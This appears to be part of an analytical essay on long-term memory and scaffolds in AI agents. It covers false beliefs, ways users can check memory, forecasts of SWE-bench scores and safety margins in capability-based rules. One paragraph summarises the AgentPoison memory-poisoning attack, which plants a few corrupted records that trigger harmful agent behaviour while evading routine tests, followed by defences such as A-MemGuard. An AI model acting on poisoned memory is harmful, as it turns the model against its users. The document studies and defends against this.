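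False beliefs can persist within a single long task too. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. According to Google's report, Gemini spent many hours looking for tea in the original game. The mistake came from what the model had learned in training, but the report adds that misinformation can take a very long time to undo once it gets into an agent's list of goals or its summary. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game.

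The survey *Always-On Agents* describes a related problem, in which a months-old summary overrides newer evidence because the summary matches the search better. The survey classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers have paid more attention to collecting and retrieving information than to correcting or withdrawing it. The rarest capability is undoing the effects of a bad record. For example, if a wrong address has led to an order, an email and a note about a successful delivery, correcting the address leaves all three in place.

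Someone may also plant a false record deliberately. Chen, Xiang and colleagues reported in *AgentPoison* (2024) that corrupting less than 0.1 per cent of an agent's store caused the intended harmful behaviour in over 80 per cent of attempts on average. Performance on ordinary requests barely changed, so a routine test would probably have missed the problem. These attacks were experimental, so they give an idea of what is possible but not of how often it happens to real users.

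One defence is to compare memories with each other. *A-MemGuard* (2025) retrieves several related records, checks what each would lead the agent to do, and treats a record as suspect if it would lead to a different action from the rest. Its developers report that this reduced successful attacks by over 95 per cent with little loss of performance. The method needs several records to compare, so it should work better on records of hundreds of similar tasks than on a single fact like a delivery address.

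### What people can check

Du noted that stored text is easier to inspect than facts in the weights. This helps users as well as developers. If a help desk cites the shop's returns policy, the customer can open the passage and check whether it supports the answer.

ChatGPT can show which past chat, file or email contributed to an answer, and Claude links to old conversations that it refers to. However, OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT shows may not include every factor that shaped a response, and that ChatGPT's memory summary omits some details. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini usually labels answers that used saved information, but sometimes displays the label by mistake.

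A more reliable check is to remove the memory and ask again. Gemini has a button that repeats an answer without personalisation, and ChatGPT lets users start a temporary chat that ignores their memories. Answers vary anyway, so it takes several repetitions to get a fair idea of whether memory made the difference. A company could also keep dated copies of a memory store and run the same model with each. If an assistant had become more flattering since January, this would show whether the notes or a new version of the model was responsible.

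Errors in stored memory are also easier to correct than errors in the model itself. A customer can change a wrong address without affecting anyone else. Users had no entry to delete when GPT-4o became too flattering, so OpenAI had to restore the previous version of the model for everyone.

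## Forecasts and how they turned out

If scaffolds bring sudden jumps in capability, forecasts of what agents can do should often be wrong. In February 2025, researchers published separate forecasts for January 2026 for agents with simple scaffolds and for the best agents. That date has now passed.

### Predicting the gain from a technique

Their method built on earlier work with plain models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single weighted average of the scores captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three such averages together captured about 97 per cent.

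They then fitted S-shaped curves relating this general capability to performance on a harder test. To forecast how much a technique would help, they fitted one curve to results without it and another to results with it. The distance between the curves at a given level of capability is the expected gain. On a set of school mathematics problems, curves fitted to weaker models predicted the results of stronger ones fairly accurately. The gain from step-by-step reasoning grew strongly with capability, while the further gain from majority voting grew much less.

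Forecasters can therefore predict the gain from an addition even when the gain varies with the model, as long as the addition itself stays the same. Step-by-step reasoning and majority voting are short, fixed procedures, but developers keep redesigning scaffolds and memory systems, which makes their future gains harder to extrapolate.

### A forecast for simple and well-designed scaffolds

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted agents' scores from little more than the calendar:

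1. They took each model's rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. This rating serves as the measure of general capability.
2. They fitted a straight line to the release dates and ratings of the models that were the best available when they came out.
3. They tested models on an agent benchmark and fitted an S-shaped curve that relates rating to score.
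4. For a future date, they read the expected rating off the line and the expected score off the curve.

In symbols:

rating = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + d × rating)))

The second formula keeps every score between 0 and 1. The researchers first tested the method on 38 older models and six benchmarks that didn't involve agents, using early results to predict later ones. Its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. A version that used Ruan and colleagues' capability measure did slightly better, but Arena ratings were available for more of the leading models. Some of these trial forecasts were for only two months ahead.

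The "low-elicitation" agent forecast used results from 17 models, all run in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best published results, most of which came from different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked software repair tasks, in the simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent in the best public one.

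The official leaderboard shows a similar range. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found nine scaffolds that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with scores from 33.6 to 63.4 per cent.

### What the agents scored

The forecast was too low for simple scaffolds and somewhat too high for the best agents.

| | Forecast for January 2026 (%) | Closest result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54 | 76.8 |
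| Best agents | 87 | 79.2 (official leaderboard) or 80.9 (developer's own test) |
| Gap (points) | 33 | 2.4 or 4.1 |

The first result comes from a test of many models in the same plain scaffold, which SWE-bench describes as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) points out that the benchmark's maintainers ran the test themselves, so the figures don't come from the companies that sell the models. The gu-log post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first, with 76.8 per cent.

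Liu and colleagues report a top official score of 396 out of 500 tasks (79.2 per cent) among submissions up to the end of 2025. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to *SWE-bench Verified* on the results site There's AI For That. The first score above 87 per cent on that site is 87.6 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The high forecast was about three months too early, a modest error for a prediction made almost a year ahead.

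The low forecast missed by 23 points, more than twice the typical error in the earlier trials. Pimpale and colleagues expected simple scaffolds to reach 90 per cent in January 2028. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent with a minimal scaffold, at least 16 months earlier than they forecast.

Most of the error therefore came from expecting too large a gap between scaffolds. A better scaffold had added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but the two scores for Opus 4.5 differ by only four. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out reasoning models, and the 76.8 per cent came from Opus 4.5 with high reasoning effort. Newer models can probably do on their own much of the planning, testing and retrying that older scaffolds organised, as the absorption argument predicts.

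### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Faulty tasks may also have narrowed the gap. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. The company had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests lower the best agents' scores most, because weaker agents would fail many of those tasks anyway.

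OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original human repairs, presumably because they were in the training data. This contamination can raise scores in any scaffold, so part of the 23-point surprise may come from memorised answers. Liu and colleagues checked for contamination and found no clear tendency for the top ten agents to do better on older tasks. But recent models may have seen repairs of every age, which this check would not detect.

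A replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, gives some evidence that the scaffold gap has shrunk for strong models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 54.7 per cent in Codex and 50.5 per cent in a scaffold with only a command line. The gap was 25 points for the older GPT-5 and almost 15 for the small GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4's scores were far below the maximum, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its smaller gap.

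The gap between simple scaffolds and the best agents also depends on how much work people have put into scaffolds for a given test. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55 per cent for simple scaffolds and 66 per cent for the best agents. They attributed this smaller gap to the lack of effort on Cybench scaffolds so far. A forecaster who assumes the gap will stay small could miss a jump in scores when developers start working on the task.

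### Scores and rankings

The ranking of agents may be easier to predict than their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. To save money, the study tested running each new agent on only some of the tasks and estimating its full result from those. Its predictions therefore fill in the rest of a test and are little guide to how next year's agents will perform.

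In the table, rank correlation is 1 when the estimated and true orders are identical. R² is 1 when every estimated score is exact, and 0 when the estimates are no better than giving every agent the average score. The figures come from the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark.

| Agents whose results Ndzomga estimated | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
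| Agents with a scaffold missing from the earlier data | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Score estimates became much worse for unfamiliar scaffolds, while rank estimates barely changed. But scores were hardest to estimate for a random fifth of the agents, so unfamiliar scaffolds can't be the only cause of the poor estimates. Most of the benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each.

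Ndzomga tested whether a model in a given scaffold keeps its place when it attempts fewer tasks. The stable rankings are therefore compatible with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that changing the scaffold reordered many models on GAIA. Both studies took their GAIA results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable the rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold) and of the models themselves were on the same leaderboard. Their measure runs from 0, when a ranking is all noise, to 1, when it would stay the same in a new test. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark.

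Running more tasks does little to improve the ranking of models. With unlimited tasks, the highest possible reliability on one benchmark is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(match) / number of scaffolds)

V(model) is how much models' average scores across scaffolds differ. V(match) is how much scores vary because some models suit some scaffolds better. If the two are equal, testing with two scaffolds limits reliability to 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, however many tasks there are. Ten scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.91.

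Some apparent effects of scaffolds are measurement errors. On one customer-service test, the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialised one by 13 points. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grading software, which ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way. The general-purpose agents often ended it differently, so about half of their attempts were recorded as failures without being graded. When Liu graded those attempts too, the two scaffolds tied. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error.

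This affects one benchmark, so it doesn't explain the reordering on GAIA. Liu and colleagues' SWE-bench records also show a scaffold's advantage changing from model to model. The scaffold epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Developers submitted these results, and the scaffolds may have changed between submissions. Still, a forecaster who assumed the first advantage would hold for the new model would have predicted almost twice the actual figure.

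### Memory and scaffolds in timeline forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work treat scaffolds in several ways. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon in its timeline model, which it continued to update in 2026. That trend already includes past improvements in scaffolds, so the forecast needs no separate figure for them as long as they keep contributing at about the same rate.

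That contribution may have been uneven even in the past. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time on scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others, and that METR treats its measurements as lower bounds. These differences affect any forecast based on the trend.

Long-term memory hardly affects METR's trend, so the AI Futures Project's model can account for it only indirectly, by assuming that an AI needs a longer time horizon before it can take over real programming work. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead includes a memory breakthrough. In March 2027, a fictional company develops a form of memory richer than written text, and its research speeds up.

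Aschenbrenner treats scaffolds as a separate boost, part of what he calls "unhobbling". Pimpale and colleagues separate the two similarly in their low and high forecasts. The main risk of this approach, as their results show, is that the boost can shrink as the models improve.

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is more sceptical because he thinks continual learning still needs a breakthrough. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. SWE-bench results don't count against this forecast because each task starts afresh, so the benchmark doesn't test learning on the job.

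### Safety rules that depend on tested capability

AI companies use capability tests to decide which protections a model needs. Suppose a rule requires stronger protections once a model can complete half of the dangerous tasks in a test. If the model's scores differed between scaffolds as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did on SWE-bench Verified, a company using the simple scaffold would measure 33 per cent and release the model without the stronger protections. Anyone with the best scaffold could then get it to complete 62 per cent of the tasks.

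The rule depends on the score itself, so stable rankings don't solve this problem. Knowing that one model is safer than another doesn't show whether either is below the limit. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they studied.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer in 2023. A company would estimate how much later additions could improve a model while it is in use, and introduce protections at least that far below the dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous ability normally appears in models trained with 100 units of compute, and the company expects later additions to be worth a fivefold increase in compute. It should then apply the protections to models trained with 20 units or more.

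It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. A company that looked only at Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified might allow four points for better scaffolds, but GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points or more on ARC-AGI-3 when its scaffold kept its earlier reasoning. A small gap between scaffolds on a popular coding benchmark is therefore a poor guide to tasks for which few people have tried to build good scaffolds. These may well include dangerous tasks, which ordinary companies have no commercial reason to work on.

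The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the company test models with the best available scaffolds and almost no safety refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound, because scaffolds continue to improve, and calls for new assessments when methods change. This addresses poor scaffolding at the time of the test, but the framework doesn't set a numerical margin for later improvements.

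The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, including suitable scaffolds and tools. These methods must at least match what a realistic attacker could do and the conditions in which the company expects people to use the model. When companies decide how much risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for abilities the tests missed. Each company chooses the size of its margin.

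Testing a product with long-term memory under its expected conditions of use should mean testing it with a well-filled memory store. Testers could fill the store with simulated conversations before release, then repeat the tests, with users' permission, on stores that have grown through real use.
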